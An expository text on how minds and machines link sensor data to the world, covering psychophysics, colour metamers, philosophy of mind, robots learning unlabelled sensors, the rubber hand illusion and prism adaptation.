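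Fechner's law depends on his decision to treat all just noticeable differences in sensation as equal. In the 1950s the American psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to assign numbers to the strength of their sensations, and found that the numbers followed a power of the stimulus intensity rather than its logarithm. For brightness the power was about one third, so a light had to be eight times as intense to look twice as bright. The two methods can disagree even when the data contain no errors, because each relies on a different assumption about how to convert behaviour into units of sensation.

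A camera register poses no such problem, because its units are the numbers it stores. If a sensor stores brightness in logarithmic steps of 2%, doubling the light raises the stored number by 35, and anyone can check this by reading the memory.

Fechner also distinguished the relation between outside stimuli and sensation from the relation between brain activity and sensation, which he called inner psychophysics. His experiments measured only the outer relation. He believed that the logarithm arose in the inner one, but later recordings from sensory nerves showed that receptor cells compress strong signals before they reach the brain. The robot's rule could likewise start from the light in the room or from the voltages in the register, and the two versions will have different shapes if the sensor compresses its input.

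### Different lights, one colour

The details of the mapping are much better established for colour vision. Most people have three kinds of cone cell, called L, M and S, which respond most strongly to long, medium and short wavelengths. Each cone's response depends on the sum of the light at every wavelength, weighted by the cone's sensitivity to that wavelength, so one cannot tell from its signal which wavelengths contributed.

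Suppose one unit of light at each of three wavelengths produces the following responses, rounded for the example. The S cones' response to all three is negligible.

| Light | L response | M response |
|---|---|---|
| 540 nanometres, green | 8 | 10 |
| 580 nanometres, yellow | 10 | 6 |
| 640 nanometres, red | 3 | 0.5 |

Half a unit of the green light gives 4 and 5, and two units of the red light give 6 and 1. Together they give 10 and 6, the same as one unit of pure yellow light. A person who sees the mixture beside the pure light in otherwise identical conditions can't tell them apart, although a prism would show the difference. Colour scientists call such pairs metamers, and screens depend on them to make a picture of a lemon look yellow without any yellow lamps.

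These matches are common. The eye reduces a spectrum measured at 31 wavelengths from 31 numbers to three, which leaves 28 independent ways to change the spectrum without changing the cones' responses, as long as the amount of light at each wavelength doesn't fall below zero. A camera with three colour filters loses information in the same way. But its filters rarely have the same sensitivities as human cones, so it may record a difference between lights that look identical to a person, or miss a difference that a person can see.

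Matching experiments require only judgments of "same" and "different", not a theory of what yellow is like. Predicting the colour someone sees from their cone responses is harder, because a patch that produces the same three responses can look different against a different background. A bridge rule for human colour perception would therefore need to account for the surroundings as well as the three cone responses to the patch.

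### Should there be laws of experience?

Suppose neuroscientists completed such a map, from every pattern of brain activity to the colour a person sees. The philosopher Herbert Feigl thought it would be a mistake to leave it as a list of laws. In his essay *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1967, first published in 1958), he called such laws "nomological danglers". They would link brain events, which any observer can check, to a person's experiences, which no one else can check independently, and no physical measurement would come out differently if the laws were false.

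Feigl's remedy was to identify experiences with features of neural processes. Closer to Truth's *Feigl's Double Knowledge of Raw Feels* explains that, in his view, a person knows such a feature in one way by having the experience, and scientists know it in another way by describing it. Words for experiences and words for neural processes are not synonyms, so the identity is a factual discovery. If the identity holds, no extra law is needed to link the neural process to the experience. Multiple realization challenges any general version of this claim, since one kind of experience may occur in quite different brains.

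Donald Davidson held that each particular mental event is a physical event, but denied that strict laws could connect mental kinds to physical kinds. His argument, in the 1970 paper "Mental Events", concerned beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone who takes an umbrella may believe that it is raining, or may believe that it is dry and want to return the umbrella to a friend. To tell which, an observer has to find the beliefs and desires that make the best overall sense of what the person says and does. Standards of rationality therefore guide every such attribution, and physics has no counterpart to them. Davidson concluded that no strict law could link a brain state to a belief, because we attribute them by different standards. His critics replied that geology has no strict laws either, and that his argument applies poorly to sensations such as pain, which need not fit a rational pattern.

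The argument barely applies to the robot's reading. Twenty-four voltages encode yellow under the camera's format, whether or not that interpretation helps make sense of anything else the robot does. The argument would matter if a designer chose a richer percept, such as "the robot believes there is a lemon on the table", because the designer would then have to interpret the robot's behaviour as a whole.

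Unlike Feigl, David Chalmers accepted danglers. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he argued that a complete physical account explains what a brain does but leaves open why any experience accompanies it. He claimed that we can coherently imagine a physical duplicate of a person that has no experience at all, and concluded that the physical facts alone do not guarantee experience. He proposed adding basic laws that connect physical facts to experience, and compared this to the addition of electric charge to physics in the nineteenth century, after attempts to explain electromagnetism mechanically had failed. Under one of his candidate laws, systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same kind of experience. Applying this law requires an account of when a physical system has a given organization. Physicalists generally answer that being able to imagine a difference does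 not show that it is possible, since people could once imagine water without H₂O even though water is H₂O.

### Register readings between identity and law

A designer can write a rule that predicts a robot's register contents without settling this dispute. Feigl and Chalmers could both accept that certain voltages encode yellow, and an engineer can confirm it with a voltmeter. The register contents are not a dangler, because they affect what the robot does next. But the dispute returns if the designer uses "percept" to mean what seeing yellow is like for the robot, supposing it is like anything.

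The choice between identity and law remains open, and it affects the argument about what a reasoner should expect after its hardware breaks. If the robot's reading is identical to the event of its register holding a certain code, then no reading can occur once the register has melted, and the robot can exclude every bridge program that goes on producing data from the puddle. The two-part prior lacked this kind of further restriction on bridge programs. If a law merely links readings to the register, the robot has to consider whether the law also covers puddles, and give some probability to the possibility that it does.

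Identity does not make the bridge program shorter, though, because the program still has to include the register's address and the colour code. Token physicalism helps even less with prediction, because the robot can't infer from "every reading is some physical event" which event the next reading will be. To predict readings, the robot needs a general rule, which might cover only patterns of electric charge in this make of chip, or anything that plays the register's role in the robot's program. A narrow rule of the kind Kim proposed for human pain may work well for years, but it will no longer apply if a technician installs a different make of chip.

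## How a machine can learn what its sensors measure

A robot with an unfamiliar sensor chip has to work out what the chip measures. In the simplest version of this problem, a program receives a list of numbers at every moment and sends a list back, with no labels on either. Some of the incoming numbers may come from a camera and others from a thermometer, and one of the outgoing numbers may turn a wheel. Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, gave such a program control of a simulated robot. The program learned to follow walls and recognise a corner it had visited before.

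### Twenty-nine unlabelled channels

The robot was a point moving around a room of six metres by four. It had 29 sensors, each with a value between 0 and 1. Twenty-four of them measured the distance to the nearest object, each in a different direction, up to one metre, though one was broken and always read 0.2. Another measured the battery's voltage. The last four formed a compass, in which only the sensor closest to the robot's heading read 1. Two motor signals set the speeds of the left and right treads. The program started with the number of sensors and motor signals, and the fact that nothing would change while both motor signals were zero.

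It began by sending random motor signals and holding each pair for one second. After five minutes it had 3,000 readings from every sensor. It then compared the sensors in pairs, on the principle that neighbours in a well-built array usually have similar values. One measure of dissimilarity was the average gap between two sensors at the same moment:

d₁(i, j) = the average over time of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Suppose sensor A reads 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90 at three moments, B reads 0.35, 0.45 and 0.90, and C reads 0.80, 0.20 and 0.40. On average, A and B differ by about 0.03, and A and C by about 0.43. The program's other measure ignored timing and compared how often each sensor's value fell in each part of the range. This measure separates a touch sensor, which reads only 0 or 1, from a light sensor, which can also read any value in between.

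The program counted two sensors as similar if, on both measures, the gap between them was less than twice the gap between either one and its closest match. Distance sensors on opposite sides of the robot face different walls, so their readings may have little in common. The program therefore also grouped sensors that were connected by a chain of similar ones. This put all 23 working distance sensors in one group, while the broken sensor, the battery sensor and the four compass sensors were each in a group of their own. Computing the average gaps for 406 pairs over 3,000 readings took about 1.2 million subtractions, which a computer can do quickly.

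The program recovered the layout of the group by treating the average gaps as if they were physical distances. It used metric scaling, a standard technique that places points so that the distances between them match a given list. Matching all 253 distances among 23 sensors exactly can take up to 22 dimensions, but the program kept only two because they accounted for most of the variation. After some further adjustment, the points formed a ring in the right order, with an empty space where the broken sensor belonged. Pierce and Kuipers repeated the experiment with a simulated camera that moved over a photograph of the Oregon coast, and the program arranged the camera's 25 light sensors in a five-by-five grid.

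The ring is part of a bridge rule. It specifies which channels are adjacent, but not what the numbers measure. If every sensor had reported closeness instead of distance, so that 0.3 became 0.7, the gaps, and therefore the ring, would have been the same.

### From random signals to following a wall

Once it had a layout, the program could detect movement across it. A dip in the readings that passes from one sensor to the next means that something has moved relative to the robot. The program tried 32 combinations of motor signals, repeated each in many places over 20 minutes, and averaged the movement each produced. Obstacles differ from place to place, so their effects tend to average out, leaving the effect of the motor signals on the ring.

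The program then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a set of data. The largest pattern was a rotation of everything around the ring, and the next largest was the one that forward motion produces. By looking for motor signals that would cause each pattern on its own, the program discovered that its body could turn and move forward. For rotation it found −0.66 and 0.74, which run the treads in opposite directions, and for forward motion it found 0.74 and 0.68, which run them in the same direction.

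To steer, the program needed a quantity it could control. It generated candidates from the raw readings, such as their overall maximum and the low points around the ring, and tested whether its motor signals changed them predictably. The low points passed the test. A person would call each one the distance to a nearby wall. Turning on the spot didn't change this distance. Advancing reduced it if the low point was at the front of the ring, increased it if at the back, and left it constant if directly to one side. The program could therefore follow a wall by advancing with the low point at its side and correcting any drift with small turns. Pierce and Kuipers had supplied general templates for this kind of feedback control, but no information about walls.

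The model of the sensors and motors still worked after the robot was moved to a T-shaped room, where the program relearned wall-following from scratch. The new behaviours then worked in an empty rectangular room.

The program failed in two other rooms. In one that was only half a metre wide, opposite sensors often had similar readings, because both faced a nearby wall or the length of the room. The best layout then needed four dimensions, and the program found three basic motions although there were only two. It had mistaken a regularity of the room for one of its sensors, which is a risk for any reasoner that learns about its body and its world from the same data. In a circular room three metres across, the program identified turning and advancing correctly but found nothing it could control. A robot that advances alongside a curved wall soon gets closer to it, so the readings no longer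 reliably stayed the same, as they had alongside straight walls.

Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, in *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, later described the 1997 work as solving a very restricted version of the problem, and set out to extend it to physical robots. (The SSH, or spatial semantic hierarchy, is Kuipers's scheme for building maps in stages, from raw sensor data up to a network of places.)

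### Counting the dimensions of space

The ring emerged because neighbouring sensors behaved alike. Mixing the channels, so that each input was a random blend of all 29 sensors, would have destroyed that similarity. Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, looked for a property that does not depend on how a body is wired. They showed that a simulated organism with arbitrary input and output connections could work out the number of dimensions in what it would call physical space.

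The idea comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote about it in 1895. An agent can cancel some changes in its data by moving, even though no motor command caused them. Suppose a lemon is the only thing in a robot's view. If someone slides it ten centimetres to the left, the robot can roll ten centimetres to the left and get its old image back. If the lemon turns brown, no amount of rolling will restore the image. Poincaré called the changes that movement can cancel displacements, and thought that the notion of space developed from them.

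The number of independent displacements follows from three other counts. Let m be the number of independent ways in which the data can change when only the agent moves, e the number when only the surroundings change, and b the number when both change. Then

d = m + e − b

Either the agent or its surroundings can produce a displacement, so m + e counts each displacement twice. The combined count b includes each one once, so d = m + e − b.

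For example, if the robot is on a straight rail and the lemon is on another rail beside it, the image depends on two quantities, the lemon's position relative to the robot and its ripeness. The robot can change only the relative position, so m is 1. The surroundings can change both, so e is 2. When the robot and the surroundings change together, only the same two quantities vary, so b is 2. That gives d = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, the one dimension of the rail.

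The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, a software version of the 2003 method, sets out the steps. The agent first discards inputs that stay constant when its surroundings change but it sends no command, such as the signals from its own joints. It then collects data in three rounds, one for each count, and uses a statistical technique to find how many independent directions the changes have. Such techniques rank the directions by how much of the variation lies along each, and the agent counts only the directions before the amounts drop sharply.

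In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues applied a more robust version of the method to a virtual rat's head. The head had two eyes with 40 light-sensitive cells each, two ears and eight whiskers. The simulation randomly mixed these 90 signals into 300 inputs and used another random mixing to link 300 motor outputs to the head's 16 settings. Six of the settings controlled the head's position and orientation. Each eye had three more for its direction, one for its pupil and one for its eyelids.

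The algorithm found that m was 14, two fewer than the number of settings. This was correct, because an eye's pupil and eyelids both affect only the total amount of light that enters it. The surroundings consisted of nine lights that could move in three dimensions, and the algorithm found that e was 27. With both moving, b was 35. Hence

d = 14 + 27 − 35 = 6

A rigid object in three-dimensional space can move in six independent ways, by shifting along three axes and turning about three. The algorithm also found motor commands that moved the head as a rigid whole, whereas random commands had moved the head, eyes and eyelids without coordination.

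The random mixing did no harm because the method depends only on which changes leave the data the same. Philipona and colleagues illustrate this with a light sensor of unknown design near a single lamp. A reading of 7 is uninformative by itself, but the reading stays at 7 wherever the sensor goes on a sphere centred on the lamp. A sensor with a completely different scale would also give a constant reading there.

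Because d counts every kind of cancellable change, it can differ from the number of dimensions of space. Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, simulated a head that could turn but not travel, with three lights that moved on a sphere around it. Their formula gives 9 + 6 − 12 = 3. The simulated space had three dimensions, but the 3 here counts rotations. The formula would have given 6 if the head and lights could also have shifted position.

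Some cancellable changes aren't spatial. The Neurorobotics Project gives the example of a light that becomes twice as bright, which an organism can compensate for by half-closing its eyes. If the virtual rat's nine lights could also have brightened and dimmed, its total should have been seven. To tell such changes from spatial ones, an agent has to study how changes combine. Turning and then stepping forward leads to a different place from stepping forward and then turning, while closing the pupils a little has the same effect before or after a step. Philipona and colleagues had started experiments of this kind to separate translations from rotations.

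*Space as an invention of biological organisms* goes further, concluding that an organism can arrive at spatial notions without any real physical space, as long as its data contain cancellable changes. The count therefore narrows a reasoner's possible pairs of world program and bridge program, but does not determine a single pair. Any pair that fits the rat's data must reproduce the six displacements, but the world program doesn't have to store its contents in three-dimensional coordinates.

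### What movement adds

Both methods rely on action because a program often can't tell from incoming data alone whether the sensor or the world has changed. If a camera image shifts 20 pixels to the right, the camera may have turned left or the whole scene may have slid right. A program that sends motor commands can test this by repeating its last command. If that command turned the camera, repeating it will shift the image again, and it will do the same in other rooms. If the scene slid by itself, the image probably won't shift again.

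The rat could cause 14 kinds of change, six of which were displacements. The lights could not imitate the other eight, which corresponded to the directions of the rat's two eyes and the amount of light entering each. The lights could produce 21 kinds of change that the rat could not cancel, because they altered the lights' positions relative to one another. An agent that never moved would find only that the lights could produce 27 kinds of change, and could not separate the six displacements from the other 21.

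Animals seem to need movement too. Pak (2025), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, cites Richard Held and Alan Hein's experiments, in which kittens had to move themselves, rather than be moved passively, to learn to recognise a drop by sight. People adapting to a new or distorted sense also need feedback from their own actions.

### Conditions a general learner cannot count on

Pierce and Kuipers assumed a world that stands still whenever the robot does, with no pedestrians and no momentum. Their sensors had no noise, and readings changed smoothly almost everywhere as the robot moved. They warned that real sonar readings may not change this smoothly, because hard surfaces can reflect sound like mirrors. The average gap is also calculated from raw values, so similar sensors must share a scale. If half of a camera's cells reported in volts and the other half in millivolts, the program would probably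 sort them into separate groups.

Philipona and colleagues make weaker assumptions about the encoding but stronger ones about what the data reveal. They assume that whenever the sensors stay still, every change in the surroundings changes the data. A lemon rolling around inside a closed cupboard violates this assumption. Counting m also requires a period in which only the agent moves. An agent can hold its own motors still, but not the rest of the world. In the rat simulation, the experimenters held the surroundings still. Pak notes that the simplest mathematical version of this theory still assumes that only the agent's actions change its sensory state, and that adding a changing environment is an open research problem.

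Laflaquière and colleagues also found that the usual linear count was reliable when no movement exceeded a millionth of a degree, but became less accurate as the movements grew, because the relation between movement and sensation is not linear. A standard non-linear method did worse, and never estimated m or b correctly at any size of movement. They traced its failure to data that were stretched in some directions and squashed in others, and proposed that the agent choose its movements to spread the data more evenly.

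A more basic assumption is that the program already has its list of channels. Someone has connected the 29 sensors to its input, so it never has to work out which physical states are its data. It learns where the sensors are relative to each other, and its model contains no memory cells or cables. If a technician swaps the cables of two distance sensors, the program can wander around again, recompute the gaps and put the two channels in their new places on the ring. Pierce and Kuipers give tolerance of faults and manufacturing variation as a reason to learn the layout. But the program could not predict the swap's effect in advance, which a reasoner with a full bridge hypothesis could do.

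The simulated robot also could not find its own body among the things it sensed, because it was a single point and never appeared in its own readings. Philipona and colleagues hoped to study next the changes that affect only the body, which should reveal how its joints divide it into parts. Eventually they hoped to pick out separate objects in the surroundings.

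## How brains decide which body is their own

Unlike Pierce and Kuipers's simulated robot, people have to tell their own body apart from the things around it. Someone at a crowded dinner table may see a dozen hands and feel a touch on one finger, and their brain has to link the touch to the right hand. The brain normally does this so quickly and reliably that people don't notice it. In 1998 Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen found a simple way to make this process go wrong, which researchers now call the rubber hand illusion.

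### Two paintbrushes and a rubber hand

Ten people each sat with their left arm on a small table, hidden behind a screen. In front of them lay a life-sized rubber model of a left hand and arm. While they looked at the model, the experimenters stroked it and the hidden hand with two paintbrushes, matching the timing of the strokes as closely as they could. After ten minutes, the participants described the experience in their own words and answered questions about nine sensations. They seemed to feel the brush they could see, as if the rubber hand had sensed the touch. Eight of the ten spontaneously described the rubber hand as their own.

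A second experiment tested whether the illusion also changed where participants felt their real hand to be. Before and after a longer session, participants closed their eyes and slid their right index finger along a straight edge under the table until it seemed to line up with the left one. After the illusion, they stopped an average of 23 millimetres closer to the rubber hand than before, and the longer they said the illusion had lasted, the larger the shift. This shift is called proprioceptive drift (proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are). In a control group, the experimenters stroked the two hands slightly out of time. These participants reported the illusion for 7% of the session, compared with 42% in the group stroked in time, and their reaches shifted 13 millimetres away from the rubber hand.

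The touch signals came from the same skin throughout, but the participants' brains came to assign them to a different visible object. A bridge hypothesis is supposed to allow this kind of change.

### One cause or two

The leading explanation, Bayesian causal inference, also applies to ventriloquism. When a voice comes from near a puppet's moving mouth, it seems to come from the puppet. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026) describes how this effect weakens gradually as the sight and the sound move apart, until people hear the voice and see the puppet in separate places. On this account, the brain estimates how likely the two signals are to share a cause, and combines them more strongly when a shared cause is more likely.

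In *Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference*, Samad, Chung and Shams (2015) applied this idea to the rubber hand, with a model that used the positions and timing of the signals. They compared the model with average results for groups of people. In *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership*, Chancel, Ehrsson and colleagues (2022) fitted a simpler model, based on timing alone, to each participant's answers.

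In this model, the brain measures the time gap x between a seen touch and a felt one. If one hand is the source of both, the true gap is zero, and x differs from zero only through measurement error, which has a standard deviation of σ. If the touches have separate causes, the true gap varies too, with a standard deviation of σₛ, and the error comes on top of that. Let p be the probability of a single cause before any measurement, and N(x, v) the height at x of a bell curve with its centre at zero and variance v. By Bayes' rule,

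P(one cause, given x) = p × N(x, σ²) / [p × N(x, σ²) + (1 − p) × N(x, σ² + σₛ²)]

The model predicts that a person will feel the rubber hand as their own when this probability is above one half.

When participants saw the rubber hand clearly, Chancel and colleagues' estimates averaged 0.80 for p and 116 milliseconds for σ. They set σₛ to 348 milliseconds, the actual spread of the delays in their experiment. The odds before measurement are therefore 0.80 to 0.20, or 4 to 1 in favour of one cause. If the measured gap is zero, the narrow bell curve is 3.16 times as high as the wide one, which raises the odds to 12.6 to 1, a probability of 93%. If the measured gap is 300 milliseconds, the narrow curve is 0.16 times as high as the wide one, and the odds fall to 0.62 to 1, or 38%. Separate causes become more likely than one cause when the measured gap exceeds about 276 milliseconds.

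A blurred view makes the timing harder to measure. For the poorest view in the experiment, σ was estimated at 178 milliseconds. With that much noise, a measured gap of 300 milliseconds could easily be an error, and the judgement doesn't change until the gap reaches about 417 milliseconds.

| Measured gap (milliseconds) | Probability of one cause, clear view | Probability of one cause, poorest view |
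|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 90% |
| 150 | 86% | 87% |
| 250 | 61% | 80% |
| 300 | 38% | 74% |
| 450 | 1% | 41% |

People's answers change gradually around the model's sharp threshold because the measured gap, x, varies from trial to trial. When the true gap is 300 milliseconds and the view is clear, x falls below the threshold of 276 milliseconds about 42% of the time, so the same person will sometimes answer "yes" and sometimes "no".

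### Testing the threshold

Chancel and colleagues used robots to tap a rubber hand and the participant's hidden hand six times each over 12 seconds. The taps were either simultaneous or 150, 300 or 500 milliseconds apart, with either hand first. Participants wore a headset that could turn pixels in their view white at random, with a probability of 0, 30 or 50% from one frame to the next. After each trial, they said whether the rubber hand had felt like their own. The experimenters recruited 18 people but excluded three who did not clearly experience this illusion in a preliminary test, so the results describe people susceptible to it.

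The 15 remaining participants said "yes" on 94% of trials when the taps were simultaneous and on about 20% when the taps were 500 milliseconds apart. Visual noise made the illusion more common. When the real hand was tapped first by 500 milliseconds, "yes" answers rose from 10% with a clear view to 29% with the most noise.

The rival model uses a fixed threshold, so people feel the hand as their own whenever the measured gap is below a certain value, however poor the view. If the threshold stayed at 276 milliseconds while σ rose from 116 to 178, more measurements of simultaneous taps would exceed it, and "yes" answers to those taps should fall from about 98% to 88%. In the Bayesian model, the threshold increases with the noise, so "yes" answers stay at about 98%. Participants actually answered "yes" 93% of the time with a clear view and 95% with the most noise.

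Over all the data, the Bayesian model fitted slightly better than the fixed-threshold model, averaging 0.62 against 0.60 on a measure of fit where 1 is the best possible value. Participants might have learned a separate fixed threshold for each noise level. Chancel and colleagues think this unlikely, because the noise levels came in a mixed order and nobody told participants whether their answers were right.

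The same people also judged whether the taps were simultaneous. When the two sets of answers were analysed together, the estimate of p was 0.65 for this task and 0.83 for ownership. A person can therefore notice a delay and still feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Neither number matches the experiment, in which only one ownership trial in seven had simultaneous taps. The high value for ownership may come from a lifetime of seeing one's hand in roughly that place. Chancel and colleagues acknowledge that it could also reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted.

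### The dispute over suggestibility

Researchers were already disputing that possibility. In *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion*, Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020) proposed that the illusion is at least partly a response to suggestion. When a hypnotist suggests that a mosquito has landed on their hand, some people feel it. Lush and colleagues argued that an experimenter who strokes a rubber hand in time with a real one is making a similar suggestion without words. On this view, participants' reports can be sincere without being evidence of how the brain combines sight and touch.

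They tested 353 students for both hypnotisability, on a scale from 0 to 5, and the rubber hand illusion. Agreement with statements about the illusion, on a scale from −3 to 3, was 0.57 points higher for each additional point of hypnotisability. Hypnotisability accounted for about 9% of the variation in these ratings, but only 2% of the variation in drift. It also predicted agreement after asynchronous stroking, and agreement with a statement that researchers usually include as a control, that the rubber hand had begun to look like the participant's own.

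Lush and colleagues had planned a more direct test. They told one group that synchronous stroking would produce the stronger illusion and another that asynchronous stroking would. The instructions did not detectably change what people expected, so the test could not go ahead.

In *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data by subtracting each person's rating after asynchronous stroking from their rating after synchronous stroking. Hypnotisability raised both ratings by similar amounts, so it did not predict the difference. The data were 5.7 times as probable if there was no relationship as if there was one. Even the least hypnotisable quarter of the students reported the illusion after synchronous stroking, and more strongly than after asynchronous stroking. Fiorio, Modenese and Cesari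 (2020), in *The rubber hand illusion in hypnosis provides new insights into the sense of body ownership*, had already found the same pattern when they compared 21 highly hypnotisable people with 19 who were not. The highly hypnotisable group felt more ownership overall, but synchrony made a similar difference in both groups.

The subtraction removes the effect of suggestion if suggestion adds equally to both ratings. Lush and Seth (2022), in their *Reply to* that paper, objected that participants expect more from synchronous stroking before they have felt either kind. In the group without instructions, the average expectation was 0.7 for synchronous stroking and −0.6 for asynchronous, on the same scale from −3 to 3. This expectation could lead highly hypnotisable people to have the experience, and others just to give the answer that seemed appropriate. Physical measures might not settle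 the matter either. Lush, Seth and Dienes (2021), in *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures of the rubber hand illusion*, found that people also expect the usual results for drift and for changes in how well the skin conducts electricity.

Slater and Ehrsson (2022), in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, then added the students' expectations to a statistical model of the same data. Synchrony mattered two to three times as much as hypnotisability or expectation, and expectation's contribution was negligible. This is the better evidence for Ehrsson's side, though it relies on a single rating to measure everything a person expects. Ehrsson and colleagues had also argued that the different instructions made no difference to the illusion, but that is weak evidence because the instructions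 hadn't changed the students' expectations.

An experiment that succeeded in changing people's expectations could settle more of this. *Reversing the rubber hand illusion with demand characteristics and phenomenological control* (2025) proposes giving people in the top 10% for suggestibility a direct suggestion that asynchronous stroking will produce a stronger illusion than synchronous stroking. If they then report that it does, suggestion can override timing, at least in such people. The study has not yet reported a result.

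### Shorter delays and faster brain rhythms

More recent experiments have used delays so short that participants' expectations about them seem less likely to matter. Lanfranco, Katyal and colleagues (2025), in *Conscious awareness, sensory integration, and evidence accumulation in bodily self-perception*, showed participants two rubber hands while their real hand was hidden. Robots tapped the real hand and one rubber hand at the same time, and tapped the other rubber hand between 18 and 150 milliseconds out of time. Participants then chose the rubber hand that felt more like their own. They chose the synchronous hand more often than chance when the other was out by 31 milliseconds, but not by 18.

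Participants also rated how clear the feeling was. Lanfranco and colleagues had expected some delays to affect choices but be too short to affect these ratings. Instead, the ratings began to distinguish better choices from worse ones at the same 31-millisecond delay.

Lush and Seth had already warned that forced choices might reflect expectations too. A participant who noticed the delay could pick the other hand because they thought it ought to feel like theirs. But when Lanfranco and colleagues turned both rubber hands by 90 degrees, into a position no real hand could take, the choices fell to chance at every delay. Participants could still have noticed the delay, but they apparently did not choose based on timing alone.

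D'Angelo, Lanfranco and colleagues (2026) tested the model's σ more directly in *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception by modulating the temporal integration of bodily signals*. They measured the alpha rhythm, a wave of electrical activity that repeats roughly ten times a second, over a region at the back of the brain that combines sight and touch. On one theory, the brain treats signals that arrive within the same wave as simultaneous. A wave lasts 111 milliseconds at 9 hertz and 91 milliseconds at 11 hertz, so people with faster rhythms should tolerate less delay. The 46 participants fit this prediction, with a correlation of −0.65 between the rhythm's frequency and the width of the range of delays at which the illusion survived.

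D'Angelo and colleagues then applied a weak alternating current to the scalps of 30 people. Without stimulation, the width was 165 milliseconds. A current at 8 hertz, slower than the participants' own rhythms, widened it to 208 milliseconds, and a faster one at 13 hertz narrowed it to 138. A change in σ explained these shifts better than a change in p. Suggestion is a poor explanation, because participants would have had to tell the two frequencies apart and know which was supposed to strengthen the illusion.

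Other differences between people may involve both numbers. Older adults rely more on sight when judging where their hand is. *Bayesian causal inference reveals declined proprioception, increased integration bias underlie older adults' stronger visual bias in hand position perception* (2026) attributes this to less precise proprioception and a greater tendency to combine the two signals.

The illusion also changes what people feel afterwards. *Body ownership gates tactile awareness by reshaping the somatosensory functional connectivity* (2025) describes an experiment in which, after a period of stroking, a robotic hand touched only the fake hand or only the real one. If the stroking had been synchronous, participants' brains had reassigned the signals to the fake hand, and they reported more sensation when they saw a touch on the fake hand and less when the robot touched their real hand.

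### Knowing that the hand is rubber

Slater and Ehrsson note that the illusion starts within about 10 to 15 seconds for most people who experience it. The link between a touch and a visible hand therefore depends on evidence, and a few well-timed taps can change it. Researchers still dispute how much of the reported feeling comes from the senses and how much from suggestibility, but the effects of 31-millisecond delays and of the alpha rhythm would be hard to explain without some inference from timing.

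Yet participants know throughout that the hand is rubber. A single Bayesian reasoner with this knowledge would assign a probability near zero to the rubber hand being the source of its touch sensations, however the hands were brushed. The perceptual inference seems to depend on timing, position and shape, and little or not at all on what the person believes. If a brain contains something like a bridge hypothesis, it may contain two at once, one that determines where a touch seems to be and another that the person consciously believes.

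Movement can correct the brain's mistaken sense that a rubber hand is part of the body. Between trials, Chancel and colleagues asked participants to wiggle the fingers of their hidden hand. The rubber fingers stayed still, and the illusion ended.

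## How people adapt to displaced, inverted and substituted senses

Prism glasses bend light so that everything appears to one side of its true position. Movement reveals this mismatch less easily than it reveals that a rubber hand is not one's own. *The ability to maintain rhythm is predictive of ADHD diagnosis and profile* describes a test in which a person stands at arm's length from a measuring tape on a wall, looks at its midpoint, closes their eyes and points. Then they open their eyes to see where their finger landed. They do this ten times without glasses, ten times with glasses that shift the view by 15 degrees, and ten times without them again.

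At a distance of 70 centimetres, a 15-degree shift is about 19 centimetres, so people usually miss badly on their first attempts with the glasses. Their misses shrink with practice, but when the glasses come off, they miss in the opposite direction, often to their surprise. Someone who had only learned to aim to the left of what they saw could stop doing so once the glasses were off. *Facilitatory Effects of Leftward Prism Adaptation on Verbal Fluency in Japanese Speakers* (2025) therefore treats this after-effect as a sign that the link between sight and movement has changed.

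When a person wearing the glasses misses a target, the target may have moved, the eyes may be giving the wrong direction, or the arm may not be going where the person sends it. The right correction depends on which is true. If the eyes are at fault, both arms need correcting. If the right arm is at fault, only that arm needs correcting. If only the target moved, neither arm needs correcting for other targets.

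People can also improve their aim with or without a change in where they feel their hand is. In *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation* (2011), people who learned from visual errors afterwards judged their hand to be 8.8 degrees to the left of its real position, while those who learned from rewards alone showed no significant shift.

### Blaming the body or the world

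*Estimating the sources of motor errors for adaptation and generalization* (Berniker and Kording, 2008) introduces a model in which the brain divides each error between the body and the world. Its example is a thrown stone that falls short. The stone may be heavier than the thrower thought, or their arm may be weaker. If the stone is heavy, they need more effort with either arm, but only for that stone, whereas if their right arm is weak, they need more effort with that arm whatever they throw.

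The simplest version has one uncertain property of the body and one of the world, which affect the movement in the same way. Let σ_b and σ_w be the standard deviations of the two, that is, how much the brain expects each to vary. If measurement noise is negligible, Bayes' rule gives

share of the error blamed on the body = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Berniker and Kording's full model estimates 13 properties of the arm and its surroundings. It has one adjustable number, α, the ratio of the world's variability to the body's, which they set to 0.4. With that value, the simple version attributes 1 / (1 + 0.4²), or 86%, of an error to the body. If the hand ends up 10 centimetres off, the brain attributes 8.6 centimetres to the arm and 1.4 to the world.

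The two shares should carry over to new situations differently. In one experiment that Berniker and Kording simulated, people reached for targets while holding a robot's handle, which pushed the hand off course with a force that depended on the hand's speed. People who trained against a counterclockwise push and then switched hands coped with the same push slightly better than beginners. Others trained against a clockwise push, and they did worse than beginners when their other hand met a counterclockwise one. In the model, the small share attributed to the world carries over to the new hand, which helps the first group and hinders the second.

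Learning transferred from the dominant hand to the other hand, but not in the other direction. The model can reproduce this if people are less sure of their weaker arm. With α at 0.1, the simple version attributes 99% of the error to the body, which leaves almost nothing to transfer between hands. The model can also explain why people who let go of the handle after training still veered off course, though less than before. On this account, they kept correcting for the share of the error they had attributed to their bodies, but stopped correcting for the share they had attributed to the world.

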